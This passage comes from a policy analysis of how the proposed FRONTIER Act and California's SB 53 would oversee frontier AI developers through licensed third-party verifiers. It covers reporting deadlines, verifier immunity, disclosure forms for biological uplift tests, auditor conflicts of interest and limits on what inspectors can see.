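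The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the response was adequate. The developer would have to send the government its own account, along with the verifier's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report. Officials could compare the two accounts, which would make a bland summary less likely to go unnoticed. They could also order another assessment to reproduce or validate the first one.

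The seven-day deadline for correcting an outdated finding would also apply if the verifier decided that something the developer told the government about its response had become inaccurate or misleading. Suppose the company in the March example was large enough for the rule to apply, and its verifier read the biologist's memo on March 9. If the verifier decided that day that its earlier favorable finding no longer held, the federal government would learn of the change by March 16, about two weeks before California received the company's summary.

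The verifier would also have a reason to record problems. The government would have to revoke the verifier's license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This could encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, much as banks report too many transactions.

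### Immunity for the verifier

The bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, not for property loss alone. They would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused the harm. Actions that complied with the verifier's legal obligations would not count as willful misconduct.

A verifier could therefore write "this model helps novices make weapons" without worrying about being sued for it, but the developer would have no such protection. The bill doesn't keep the assessments out of court, and it requires both the verifier and the developer to keep unredacted copies for at least five years, so victims suing the developer could demand one.

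Immunity also removes one of the main penalties for careless work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a more conditional safe harbor that would protect good-faith auditing and safety research only if auditors followed established best practices. It also warns against leaving a gap in liability. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that did sloppy but honest work might lose its license, but victims still couldn't sue it.

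### Forms that leave less room for vagueness

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act specifies what a developer must say about a biological test in its summary. Khan recommends that transparency reports have a defined list of contents and a fixed schedule, that someone settle disputes over redactions, and that the regulator receive a confidential unredacted copy. The FRONTIER Act provides parts of this and allows the Under Secretary to set report formats.

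A useful form would require the date of each biological test, the model version, the safeguards in place and the full results. After an uplift trial, the developer would have to report how many novices succeeded with the model and how many succeeded without it. The developer could still explain why it considered the difference inconclusive, but it couldn't replace the numbers with a phrase like "some assistance with certain laboratory tasks".

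The form should also ask which tests the company did not run and which it abandoned. In Dye's model, companies can hide bad news because outsiders can't tell whether they have any results to report. A yes-or-no question about whether the company has run a laboratory uplift trial would remove that doubt, unless the company lied. A false "no" to the federal government would be much easier to prosecute than a vague statement that was technically true.

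Companies could still design their testing around the form. Khan notes that experts haven't agreed on how to measure biological capabilities, so a form written now could soon be out of date. Adding an open-ended question about the most worrying result not covered elsewhere on the form would help.

Requiring an executive to sign a developer's quarterly summaries could make omissions riskier. The FRONTIER Act requires a signature from the verifier's lead assessor but doesn't require an executive at the developer to sign these summaries. An executive who had to certify that a summary omitted nothing important would have a reason to question the biology team before signing. But a signed summary describing the danger would also show that a senior executive knew of it, which would help plaintiffs seeking punitive damages in California. Unless the law limited how the summary could be used against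 the company, the company might respond by giving the executive less written information.

### Who pays the inspectors?

A company that hires its own inspector can replace one that causes trouble. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from tying an annual compliance auditor's pay to the results, but it leaves most rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each hired a different verifier, a verifier that lost its client could lose its entire business.

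There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays inspectors can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

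The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure pollution than to recheck a judgment about how much a model helped a novice. But Congress could copy the design fairly easily by collecting fees from developers and assigning verifiers to them.

Khan suggests considering a simpler alternative, in which government staff would assess the models. Private inspectors are most useful when an agency has too much work, which is less likely with only a few frontier developers. Khan also points out that a government office would struggle to match what AI companies pay experts. Developers might also be more guarded with the office if it belonged to the department that could suspend their models. A private verifier would not fully avoid this problem. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer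 the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

### What an inspector can't see

Verifiers also depend on the developer for access. The FRONTIER Act entitles them to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for their work, and a developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. The developer could still dispute what was necessary, or impose security rules that slowed the inspection. The verifier would have to describe any serious limits in its report, so officials would at least know that something was missing.

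Disputes over documents prepared by lawyers would be harder to resolve. The bill's section on verifiers doesn't explicitly protect a developer's privilege if it shows a verifier a confidential legal memo. The developer could reasonably refuse to hand the memo over, since a court might later let plaintiffs see it too. A company that expected frequent inspections might therefore ask its lawyers to direct more of its biological research.

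Even cooperative companies are difficult to check thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and says that the best current practice reaches only the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth, which isn't yet technically or organizationally feasible. The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless require a verifier to certify that its report omitted nothing material. A verifier could honestly certify this without knowing about a test the company had hidden.

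A company could also run fewer tests or write less down, since each inspection would add readers for its internal memos and create another file that plaintiffs could request. Interviews and employees who came forward on their own would help fill gaps in the notes, but they couldn't supply results for tests the company never ran.

The verifier could overcome that problem by testing the model itself. In the worked example, the company stopped testing once a recorded finding added more than $30 million in legal exposure. If a verifier had a 50% chance of finding the same danger after release, skipping the test would avoid the damaging record only half the time, and the company would lose the early warning. It would therefore do better to test first unless the exposure exceeded $60 million. With an exposure of $35 million, any chance of detection above one in seven would make testing worthwhile.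 The bill would let verifiers examine a developer's systems, but it doesn't expressly require them to run their own biological tests.
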